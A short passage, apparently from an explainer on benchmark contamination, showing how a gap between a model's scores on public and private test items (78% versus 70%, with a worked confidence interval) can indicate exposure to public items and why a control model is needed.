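Comparing the two sets can then reveal exposure to the public items. Suppose a new model gets 78% of 1,000 public items right and 70% of 1,000 private ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 12 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the private items may be harder, so the comparison needs a control, such as an older model trained before the public items appeared.
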